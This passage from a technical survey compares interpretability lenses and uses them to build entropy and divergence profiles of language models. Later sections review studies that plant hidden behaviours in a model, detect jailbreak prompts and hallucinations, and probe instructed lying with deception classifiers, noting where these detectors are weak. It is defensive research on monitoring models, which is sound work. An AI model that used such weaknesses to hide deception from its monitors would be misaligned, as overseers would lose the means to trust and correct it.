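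The J-lens reflects tokens the model might output at later positions as well as the next one. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through that word, "orange" was the top J-lens token over a range of layers, and only the last layers switched to "edly", the piece the model was about to write. If both distributions were sharply concentrated on their top tokens, the JSD between them would be close to 1 bit. That would not mean the model had first planned to write "orange" and then changed its mind.

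The lens also has no offset. A slope measures how the output would change with the state, but predicting the output also requires its starting value. Suppose the layers after some point turn a single number h into a logit difference of 3 − h between "tea" and "coffee". At h = 1 the difference is 2, and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.88. The slope is −1, so a J-lens (ignoring normalisation) computes a difference of −1 and gives "tea" a probability of 0.27. The lens correctly shows that this part of the state pushes towards "coffee", but it fails to predict that the model favours "tea", and its entropy is 0.84 bits compared with the model's 0.53.

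Finally, nothing sets the scale of the J-lens's logits. The tuned lens is trained to match the final distribution, which calibrates its confidence. The J-lens is fitted without that distribution, and the final normalisation was fitted to ordinary final states. Gurnee and colleagues mostly report ranks. To measure how far a reading stands out from noise, they use excess kurtosis, which is high when a few scores lie far from the rest. Doubling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) leaves ranks and kurtosis unchanged but roughly halves the entropy. Ranks and kurtosis are therefore safer summaries of a J-lens reading. Its entropy can at most be used to compare inputs at the same layer, and a study that does this needs separate evidence that the entropy measures something meaningful.

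In an informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens predicted the model's own next token poorly. Across 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers compared in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 changed little. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text, instead of none, improved its average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

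*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, predicts part of this result. The review replicates the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from later tokens. Versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position are only mildly better than the logit lens, so a next-token comparison leaves out the J-lens's main strength. This does not explain why the J-lens also lost on GPT-2 when the targets were tokens one to five positions ahead. However, the models tested were small, and GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well. The small-model replication also did not test for unspoken intermediate concepts, the J-lens's main use, so it is stronger evidence against using the J-lens to predict tokens than against using it to find concepts.

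Petrowitsch and colleagues found mixed results for the J-lens on a different task. They planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, extracted directions from the changes in its weights, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word that named the behaviour. The J-lens gave a better median rank over the layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank when they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages Jacobians within clusters of similar states and weights the clusters using labelled tasks. It did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings.

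### How far conclusions survive a change of lens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numerical check. The paper tested five Pythia models on sequences that required copying a token from earlier in the text, and measured the depth at which the logit lens distribution converged to the final one. Rare tokens converged later than common ones. To see whether the logit lens had created this gap, which is expressed as a fraction of each model's depth, the paper trained tuned lenses and measured it again.

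| Model | Gap, logit lens | Gap, tuned lens | Tuned ÷ logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.151 | 0.152 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.111 | 0.138 | 1.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.76 |

Rare tokens converged later in every model under both lenses, and the order of the five models by size of gap was the same. The size of the gap differed between the lenses by up to about a quarter in either direction, so a claim such as "rare tokens need 28% more of the network" would depend on the lens. The tuned lenses were also trained on random token sequences, which may have affected their calibration on the copying task.

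Two other studies also got similar qualitative results with both lenses. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) used both to find that instruction-tuned models stabilise later than their base models. With the logit lens, the late-layer difference in KL divergence from the final output was 1.18 nats when the instruction-tuned model had its usual chat formatting and 0.55 nats without it, so the prompt format can matter at least as much as the lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though it calls this check exploratory because it used one random seed and few layers.

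Some conclusions depend on which lens is used. For each example, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and correlated it with how late in training the model had learned that example. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model settles on its answer at earlier layers for examples it learned later in training. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

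The logit lens did better than the tuned lens in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which used lens scores to predict the layer where steering works best. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the output. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens predicted the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five task types, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the logit lens correctly predicted layer 24, while the tuned lens predicted layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. The paper's explanation is that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses, while the tuned lens adds a translation that the steered model does not perform.

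That study also reports that at the last layer of a Qwen model, the score on geography questions was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with the tuned lens. This is odd because both lenses should reproduce the model's output if they are applied to the state that enters the unembedding. A gap this large is a reason to run the last-layer test before interpreting any results.

### Choosing a lens

The tuned lens is the best default for entropy or JSD curves meant to describe the model's next-token prediction. It should be trained on text similar to the text under study, and the logit lens should be used as a second reading. If training is impractical, the logit lens can be used alone at layers where its bias is small. Measuring this bias takes only two averages and a KL divergence. The logit lens is the first choice for steering and for any question about what a hidden state contributes directly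 to the output. The J-lens is the better choice for intermediate concepts that don't appear in the output, using ranks instead of entropies and only at layers where its readings are coherent. A result that changes direction depending on the lens can't yet be attributed to the model.

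## Computing and reading an entropy profile

For each token, a lens gives one probability distribution per layer, and the entropies of these distributions form a curve called an *entropy profile*. The curve shows at which layers the distribution widens or narrows. Ali and colleagues introduced the term in *Entropy-Lens*, and other researchers have since used such curves to detect false answers and harmful requests.

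### From distributions to a curve

For one token position, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Apply the lens to the hidden state after every layer, which gives the distributions p(1), p(2) and so on up to the last layer.
2. Compute the entropy H(ℓ) of each distribution.
3. Subtract each entropy from the next one to get the change at each layer, ΔH(ℓ) = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ−1).

The profile at a position describes the prediction of the next token, so studying how a model arrives at "Paris" after "The capital of France is" requires the profile at "is".

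Here is a made-up profile for a model with four layers and a vocabulary of four words:

| Layer | tea | coffee | cocoa | water | Entropy (bits) | ΔH | 2 to the power of the entropy | Words needed to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | – | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.99 | +0.64 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.72 | −0.27 | 3.3 | 2 |
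| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | −0.37 | 2.6 | 1 |

For an entropy of H bits, the *effective number of candidates* is 2^H, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Each extra bit doubles it. For an entropy in nats, the base is e instead of 2. Confusing the units matters more as entropy grows; for example, an entropy of 6 means 64 candidates in bits and 403 in nats. The example code in Ali and colleagues' paper uses natural logarithms. It also applies the final normalisation to every saved state, but the GPT-2 implementation it loads has already normalised the last one. The last value of the profile therefore comes from a state normalised twice.

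The effective number can be larger than the number of strong candidates. In the earlier example, where one token has a probability of 0.9 and the rest form a long tail of unlikely ones, it is about 4, although there is only one strong candidate.

### Averaging over tokens or keeping them apart

Profiles of single tokens vary a lot, so researchers usually combine many of them. Ali and colleagues either average the entropies across tokens at each layer, which gives one curve for a whole text, or concatenate the profiles, which keeps every value. Concatenating 32 tokens in a model with 26 layers gives 832 numbers. A classifier can then use differences between, for example, the first and tenth tokens of an answer.

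An average is easier to plot but can show a pattern that no token follows. Suppose the entropy of half the tokens drops suddenly at layer 10 and that of the other half at layer 20. The average falls in two smaller steps, and if the timing varied more, it would look like a gradual decline. Averages also distort the effective number of candidates. If one token has an entropy of 0 bits and another 10 bits, the average of 5 bits corresponds to 32 candidates, although the two tokens have 1 and 1,024. The average should be taken over the entropies, not the distributions, because the average of several confident but different predictions has high entropy.

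*Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis* (Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues, 2025) plots the spread of entropy across sentences as well as the average. The study ran 4,626 English sentences, each cut to 40 tokens, through three sizes of GPT-2. In the two larger models, the entropies at the last token spread out over several middle layers even as their average fell, so some sentences must have differed considerably from the average curve. Plotting quartiles shows this variation. Average entropy also fell along the sentence as the models had more context, so comparing the average profiles of short and long texts mixes the effect of length with the effect being studied. Comparing tokens at the same positions avoids this problem.

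### What the curve can hide

In the example table, layers 1 and 4 have the same entropy, but the top word has changed from "tea" to "coffee". The prediction can therefore change even where the entropy profile is flat. JSD between the layers or a list of the top tokens at each layer would show the change.

Low entropy in the first layers can come from the lens, as when the logit lens returned the input token in BLOOM. A later rise in entropy may then mean only that the lens has stopped picking up the input token, not that the model's prediction has become less certain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers were mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and concluded that they are hard to trust, probably because the lens cannot decode those layers. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens helps to separate the effects of the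 lens from changes in the model's prediction.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) measured entropy across layers in models using Coconut, a method in which a model reasons by feeding its own hidden states back in as input instead of writing words. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, entropy was low at every layer at the positions where hidden states were fed back, while at positions with written reasoning it started high and fell by layers 8 to 9 of 12. This could mean that the model does not keep several options open when it reasons without words. But the low entropy in early layers may also come partly from the input, which is a final-layer hidden state that the unembedding can already read. Feeding states back does not always lower entropy, however, since in a two-layer model trained from scratch, entropy was higher at the wordless positions than at the written ones.

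Entropy also doesn't always fall as accuracy improves. In all three GPT-2 models that Buonanno and colleagues tested, the share of wrong top predictions fell steadily with depth, but in the two larger models entropy rose slightly in the last layers. They suggest that these layers may allow a wider set of plausible words. Alternatively, the lens distributions just before the end may be overconfident. Training penalises misplaced confidence only in the final output, which would push the last layers to correct it.

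### Rises as widening, falls as narrowing

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as *expansion*, in which the model adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as *pruning*, in which it removes some. This interpretation requires entropy to follow the number of leading candidates and not just the thousands of unlikely tokens in the tail. It also requires neighbouring layers to share candidates, since otherwise a fall could mean that a short list had replaced an unrelated long one.

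To test the first condition, they defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than 0.6 (a top-p set with p = 0.6). By this rule, the example table has 1, 3, 2 and 1 candidates, and the number rises and falls with the entropy. In real models, they computed the Spearman correlation between ΔH and the change in the number of candidates. This correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when larger values of one quantity always go with larger values of the other. It was 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.85 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.88 for Gemma-2-2B. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

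These correlations are high enough to make the interpretation reasonable on average, but not for every layer. A long tail of unlikely tokens can raise entropy while the number of candidates stays at one. The only prompt the paper's appendix gives for this check is a question about whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year, so the correlations may rest on little text. Overlap between neighbouring layers also does not mean the final answer was among the early candidates. In the example table, each layer shares at least one candidate with the next, but layers 1 and 4 have none in common.

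### What profiles distinguish

Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt and averaged the profiles of the tokens it generated. The profiles grouped by family rather than by size. GPT models started with high entropy and gradually narrowed their predictions, while Llama models started with low entropy and had a long plateau. Within a family, the curves lined up when plotted against relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Ali and colleagues conclude that a smaller model goes through a coarser version of the same sequence.

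Profiles still contain information about size. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a profile according to the most similar labelled ones, identified a model's family with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 98% and its size class, out of four, with 96%. The random split seems to have put profiles from the same model in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have recognised individual models. The scores don't show that it would place a new model in the right family. Models in a family also tend to share a vocabulary, an architecture and much of their training recipe, and Ali and colleagues say they don't know which of these shapes the profile.

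They also tested whether the task could be identified from a model's entropy profile. They asked models to continue a short children's story from the TinyStories dataset, count its words, or state its main idea or subject. They worded each task in two ways, put the instruction before or after the story, and shuffled the story's words in some prompts. With 800 prompts per task, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the task with an AUROC between 94.8% and 98.4% across six models.

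The middle layers contributed to this result. In a version of the test on Gemma-2-2B-it, a model trained to follow instructions, the classifier reached 76.8% with the last layer alone, 86.1% with the first, middle and last layers, and 90.5% with all of them. The choice of entropy formula mattered little. In a similar test with prompts for a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics, the AUROC was 97.8% for a Llama model and 98.7% for a Gemma model. It stayed above 96% with two variants of Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy that can give more weight to rare tokens or to common ones.

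A classifier can distinguish the three tasks by their entropy profiles even if the model processes them in the same way. The answer to a counting question often contains a number, while a continuation is ordinary prose, so their tokens differ in predictability and therefore in entropy. Scrambling the stories controls for their word order but not for the form of the answers. A better test would give the model the same answers without the instructions and check whether the profiles still differ by task.

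Profiles were less informative about whether an answer was correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Ali and colleagues' classifier separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 67% to 74%. They compared it with guessing in proportion to the number of right and wrong answers, but not with the model's final confidence, so it is unclear whether the earlier layers add any information.

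### Removing the layers where entropy changes most

If expansion and pruning are real steps in a computation, removing the layers that perform them should do more harm than removing other layers. Ali and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four Gemma-2 models and two Llama-3.2 models. For each question, they ranked the layers by ΔH and skipped between 10% and 50% of them, starting with either those that had the largest rises or those that had the largest falls. They skipped a layer by setting its addition to the residual stream to zero. As a baseline, they skipped the same number of layers at random. They checked whether the model still gave the correct letter the highest probability among A, B, C and D.

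In both Llama models, skipping the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises also reduced accuracy more than skipping layers with large falls. The instruction-trained Gemma2-2B-it showed the reverse, but its base version, Gemma2-2B, followed the usual pattern. Ali and colleagues leave open whether instruction training caused the reversal. Their summary calls expansion "typically more critical".

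The test shows that ΔH can identify layers that matter to these models, but it doesn't show that they matter because they widen the set of candidates. They may matter because of their position instead. Llama profiles start low and then stay high, so their largest rise is probably near the start of the network. Every later layer depends on the output of an early layer, so removing an early layer could ruin the computation regardless of its effect on entropy. Random skipping is a weak control for this because it removes any particular early layer only some of the time.

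Because the layers were ranked separately for each question, a better control would be to remove the same layer on questions where it raises entropy a lot and on questions where it barely does. If accuracy fell equally on both, the rise in entropy would not explain the drop. The current results also can't rule out that the lens decodes the early layers inaccurately, in which case the most important "expansion" would be partly an artefact.

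### Detecting hallucinations

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. They compute three entropies per layer by applying the logit lens to the attention update, the feed-forward update and the hidden state that includes both. A model with 42 layers yields 126 numbers, which a small neural network uses to classify the answer. Such a detector can be useful even if nobody knows what the entropies mean, as long as it works on new data.

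Adding the attention and feed-forward updates together can lose information. Suppose the attention update gives two words the logits (4, 0) and the feed-forward update gives them (0, 4). Without normalisation, each has an entropy of 0.13 bits, but their sum, (4, 4), has an entropy of 1 bit. A reader could not tell from the sum alone whether the two updates strongly favoured different words or neither favoured a word. Yang and colleagues caution that a single update is only part of a hidden state, so its lens distribution is not a prediction by the model.

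They tested three instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets: HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They generally used 10,000 examples per dataset, half of them hallucinated, and kept 20% for testing. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Detector | Input | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check | Attention statistics | 56 | 55 | 54 |
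| Perplexity | Probability of the text | 64 | 60 | 65 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Output distributions | 71 | 69 | 64 |
| SEP | Hidden states | 67 | 68 | 71 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 79 | 77 | 74 |
| ICR Probe | Updates to the residual stream | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| TriLens | Three entropies per layer | 93 | 89 | 91 |

TriLens beat ICR Probe, the strongest earlier method, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. It ranked first in 11 combinations and second to SAPLMA in the other, Qwen on TriviaQA.

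An ordinary entropy profile achieves most of this performance. With a linear classifier, the entropies of the hidden states alone gave an average AUROC of 81.4%, and adding the entropies of the two updates raised it to 87.8%. Using three copies of the hidden-state entropies to match the number of inputs brought no improvement, so the gain comes from the information in the updates rather than the larger input.

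Yang and colleagues also tried using as input the JSD between each layer's lens distribution and the final one. On the four datasets, this scored about 7 points lower on average than TriLens, and adding the JSDs to TriLens changed its average by less than 0.1 points. But the JSDs used only the hidden states, while TriLens also used the two updates. Adding those updates improved the neural-network version by 5.2 points on average over all models and datasets, so the 7-point gap isn't evidence that entropy is much better than JSD when both use the same states.

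It is less certain how well the method would catch a model's own mistakes, because the models did not write the answers during the test. They read each question and answer in a single pass, and for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 the labels came with the dataset. The classifier may have learned how a model processes someone else's false answer, or differences in style between true and false answers. A baseline that used only the text would have helped to rule out the second possibility, but none of the six did. The results on unfamiliar data are somewhat reassuring, because classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another averaged 84.8% with TriLens and 73.8% with ICR Probe.

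### Detecting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of jailbreaks in how entropy changes along the prompt, rather than through the layers. They computed the lens entropy of each token at one fixed layer and measured whether it tended to rise or fall from one token to the next. Their main score, monotonicity, is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. They estimated that direction on separate data, and it was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7b.

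The experiments paired three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless ones (from UltraChat and WildJailbreak). About 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 94.1% for both Llama and Qwen, and 75.9% for Gemma. A rank correlation between entropy and token position gave an AUROC of 75% to 80% for all three models. At the last layer, the AUROC for this correlation was slightly lower for Qwen, 8 points lower for Llama, and below chance for Gemma.

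The scores fell below 50% when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, meaning the detector tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious. With benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which touch on sensitive topics, average monotonicity scores were 34.8%, 34.7% and 43.6%. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful, and they describe their work as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector. They did not check whether any of the harmful prompts succeeded.

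They attribute the signal to the trend in entropy rather than its level, but results in their appendix weaken this claim. For Gemma, the highest entropy in the prompt scored 84.2% at the same layer, better than any of the three trend measures they emphasise. For Llama, it scored 93.0% at the first layer they examined, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt. Longer prompts tend to have a higher maximum because they contain more values, so this measure depends on prompt length. Their formula also omits the final normalisation, so the magnitude of the hidden state affects the entropy. They leave comparisons with other methods, including detectors based only on prompt length or wording, to future work. Without these comparisons, there is little reason to prefer the entropy trend to a simpler check.

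### Instructed lying

The idea of using these curves to detect deception predates *Entropy-Lens*. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, started from the finding that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth. They told chat models to complete statements truthfully or falsely and kept the cases where a model did both successfully. At the last token before the answer, lies had higher entropy in the middle and later layers, and their lens distributions approached the final distribution at later layers. Their post *An Information Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* reports similar results for three models and for both the logit and tuned lenses, but a much weaker difference between lies and truthful answers on one of the datasets.

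The post also suggests that lying could raise entropy without taking extra effort, because there are more false answers than true ones. When a model truthfully names Paris as the capital of France, its prediction can have an entropy near zero. If it lies by choosing evenly among eight other cities, the entropy is 3 bits. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a Llama model told to lie about the capital of Australia. At one token the late layers predicted "Canberra" with an entropy of about 2, and at another they spread their predictions across several false cities with an entropy of about 6. The late layers also predicted an answer that the last layer then replaced, but this happened when the model wasn't lying too, so it can't be used to detect deception.

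Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether classifiers that detect deception from hidden states are actually detecting entropy. Across four Gemma 3 models and three datasets, the correlation between a classifier's score and the logit-lens entropy at the same layer never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign changed between models and datasets. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.4 percentage points. The classifiers evidently use something other than entropy, though it may not be deception. They scored equally well on cases where the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer, so they could be detecting the instruction. Kumar's result does not overturn Dombrowski and Corlouer's, because Kumar measured entropy after the answer and they measured it before. However, it gives little support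 to using entropy as a general lie detector.

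## Measuring divergence between layers

An entropy profile can stay flat while the predicted word changes, so researchers also use JSD to compare the distributions themselves. They plot two curves for each token. The first compares each layer's lens distribution with the previous layer's, and shows which layers change the prediction. The second compares each layer's distribution with the last layer's, and shows how much the prediction still differs from the final one. Researchers have used the second curve to make answers more factual and to estimate how much effort a model puts into each token, but later tests have cast doubt on both uses.

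### Two curves from the same distributions

With p(ℓ) for the lens distribution after layer ℓ, and L for the last layer, the two curves are

step(ℓ) = JSD(p(ℓ−1), p(ℓ))

remaining(ℓ) = JSD(p(ℓ), p(L))

For the four-layer example used for the entropy profile, they have these values in bits:

| Layer | tea | coffee | cocoa | water | Entropy | JSD from previous layer | JSD to last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
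| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | – | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.132 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 0.057 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.099 | 0 |

The JSD between layers 1 and 4 is 0.365 bits, although their entropies are equal. The value 0.099 appears in both curves because the final step and the last remaining divergence both compare layers 3 and 4. Checking that these two values match is a quick test of the code.

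The divergence between adjacent layers does not determine the divergence to the last layer, or vice versa. If a prediction moves from "certainly tea" to "certainly coffee" in ten equal steps of 0.1 probability, no step exceeds 0.052 bits, although the first and last predictions are 1 bit apart. If a prediction instead jumps back and forth between two wrong words, every step is large while the divergence to the last layer stays near 1 bit.

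The two curves are linked because the square root of JSD obeys the triangle inequality. Between neighbouring layers, the square root of the remaining divergence can therefore change by at most the square root of the step. A sudden fall in the remaining divergence requires a large step, but a large step does not necessarily bring the prediction closer to the final one.

### Steps between neighbouring layers

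Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured JSD between neighbouring layers in LLaVA-1.5, which passes image features and text to a 32-layer language model. They asked it to describe pictures and applied the output head to every layer. JSD was high up to about layer 18, then dropped to nearly zero. Around layer 20, the probability of the words the model went on to write rose sharply from near zero.

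Little changed after that for punctuation and for words copied from the question. For content words, such as "boy" and "standing", the divergence often jumped again in the deep layers. In the hallucination examples that Wang and colleagues show, the correct word often led until one of these late jumps, when the false one overtook it, as when "dog" replaced "sheep" for one picture.

They interpret the high values before layer 18 as a stage of rapid change in the model's knowledge. But two unrelated nonsense readings from the logit lens at early layers have a JSD near 1 bit whatever the model is computing, so the later drop may partly reflect where the lens starts to work. The late jumps are better evidence of a change in the prediction, because the lens is usually more reliable near the output.

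Small steps also don't mean that a stretch of layers has no effect. When Wang and colleagues skipped the layers with small steps before the late jumps, the descriptions kept roughly the same meaning, but little of the original description survived when they went straight from the drop to the last five layers. The longer skip also removed the late jumps, but skipping only the layers with those jumps had preserved most of the meaning and even corrected some hallucinations. The small steps may have added up, as in the tea and coffee example. These results are descriptions of individual pictures, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

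### DoLa

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, uses divergence from the last layer to change what a model writes. Chuang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 on the hypothesis that later layers add factual knowledge. If so, a token whose probability grows a lot between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be true. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the logit-lens distribution at each of a set of candidate layers, such as the upper half of the network.
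2. Select the candidate whose JSD from the last layer is largest.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is below a fraction α of the top token's. Chuang and colleagues used α = 0.1.
4. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / early probability), and apply a softmax to the scores.

Suppose the last layer gives "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the selected early layer gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. All three pass the cut-off of 0.05. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 0.83, 4 and 0.33. The softmax of their logarithms divides each ratio by their sum, which gives 0.16, 0.77 and 0.06. DoLa switches the answer from "tea" to "coffee" because the probability of "coffee" rose the most between the two layers.

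DoLa's published gains depend heavily on the scoring. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) followed the original evaluation and found that DoLa beat ordinary decoding on TruthfulQA for all six models in its main comparison. For Mistral-7B, DoLa raised the normalised score given to the set of true answers from 48.0% to 56.3%. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on the same measure and got 48% both with and without DoLa.

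Da Silva and colleagues trace part of the original advantage to a missing softmax. The evaluation added up the log ratios over an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities. Unlike log-probabilities, log ratios can be positive, so an extra token can raise an answer's score instead of only lowering it, and answers may gain or lose simply because of their length. With the softmax restored, DoLa raised the first-generation Llama 7B's score from 41% to 52%, compared with the published 64%.

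Other models gained much less. Of the ten that Da Silva and colleagues tested, only Llama 1 and Pythia 6.9B improved substantially on TruthfulQA, and Pythia lost three points on FACTOR, a test of choosing the factually correct continuation of a passage. The largest Qwen 2 model fell from 63% to 46% on TruthfulQA. Searching over candidate layers and values of α did little to change this pattern.

They suggest the method's premise is wrong. In the models they plotted, true and false answers both had very low probability until some layer, and then rose together. If an early layer gives two answers the same probability, dividing by that probability doesn't change their order.

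The JSD rule may also add less than it seems to, because it can be close to a fixed choice of layer. On LLaMA-7B, Sakai and colleagues found that it mostly picked the shallowest layer available. This is expected because divergence from the last layer tends to fall with depth, so it is usually highest at the shallowest permitted layer.

Sakai and colleagues instead tried selecting the layer using attention weights averaged over heads. One rule chose the layer with the highest attention entropy, and another chose the layer with the lowest. On Mistral-7B, both rules had the same score, within 0.1 points of DoLa's. The choice mattered more for LLaMA-7B, where the lowest-entropy rule scored 62.8% on the same measure and DoLa scored 56.5%. These comparisons use the original scoring, so they may have the same length bias.

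### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

Divergence from the last layer can also show at which layer a prediction stops changing. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* to measure effort in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They wanted a better guide to the quality of a response than its length. They reasoned that a token takes more effort if its prediction settles in a later layer.

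For the token at position t, they compute

D(t,ℓ) = JSD(p(t,L), p(t,ℓ))

M(t,ℓ) = the smallest of D(t,1), D(t,2), …, D(t,ℓ)

c(t) = the first layer ℓ at which M(t,ℓ) ≤ g

Here c(t) is the settling depth and g is a threshold. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if c(t) ≥ ⌈ρL⌉, where ρ is a fraction of the network's depth and the brackets mean rounding up. The *deep-thinking ratio* of a response is the share of its tokens that meet this condition. Chen and colleagues set g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, so a deep-thinking token in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, settles at layer 31 or later.

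The paper does not give the unit of g, but it can be inferred from another test, in which g = 0.75 still produced a useful ratio. JSD in nats never exceeds 0.693, so at that value every token would have settled at layer 1 and every ratio would have been zero. The unit must therefore be bits, provided the code computes the formula as printed and not its square root.

A threshold of 0.5 bits is looser than the word "settled" suggests. If the last layer gives a token a probability of 1, an earlier layer comes within 0.5 bits once it gives that token a probability of about 0.29, and it may still give a different token a higher probability.

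An example from GPT-OSS-120B fits the idea of effort fairly well. Words such as "and" and "is" converged in relatively shallow layers, while the symbols after "+" or "=" converged in deep layers. The answer, "13", converged in a deep layer when it first appeared and in shallower layers when it appeared again, when the model could have copied it.

### First crossing or lasting agreement

Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum M to enforce a strict notion of settling, but it has no effect on the result. M(t,ℓ) is at or below g exactly when the divergence D at some layer up to ℓ is at or below g, so M and D first reach the threshold at the same layer. A prediction therefore still counts as settled at that layer even if it changes completely in later layers.

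A token in a ten-layer model shows the difference:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD to last layer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |

This token settles at layer 3 if we count the first time its divergence falls below 0.5, but at layer 9 if the divergence must stay below 0.5 from then on. With ρ = 0.85, the deep region starts at layer 9, so the token is shallow under the first rule and deep under the second.

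Lens errors can distort the settling depth under either rule. In some models, the lens returns the input token at early layers. In a text that repeats "no no no", the first layer's reading could therefore match the final prediction by accident, and the first-crossing rule would set the settling depth at layer 1. Under the lasting rule, one bad reading in a late layer makes an otherwise stable token count as deep. Both depths can be computed from the same curve, and a large gap between them identifies tokens whose curves need a closer look.

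Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, used the lasting rule with the same values of 0.5 and 0.85. They also applied the model's final normalisation before the unembedding, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' printed formula. They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, code, logic and common-sense questions, and 46% to 76% of all generated tokens counted as deep. Spaces, punctuation and function words dominated the list of deep tokens. They conclude that the label applies to too many tokens to be informative on its own.

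They then compared these tokens with those whose final hidden states carried unusually strong information about the correct answer. About 82% of the answer-related tokens were deep, but this is less impressive given that around half or more of all tokens were deep. At most about a tenth of the deep tokens were answer-related.

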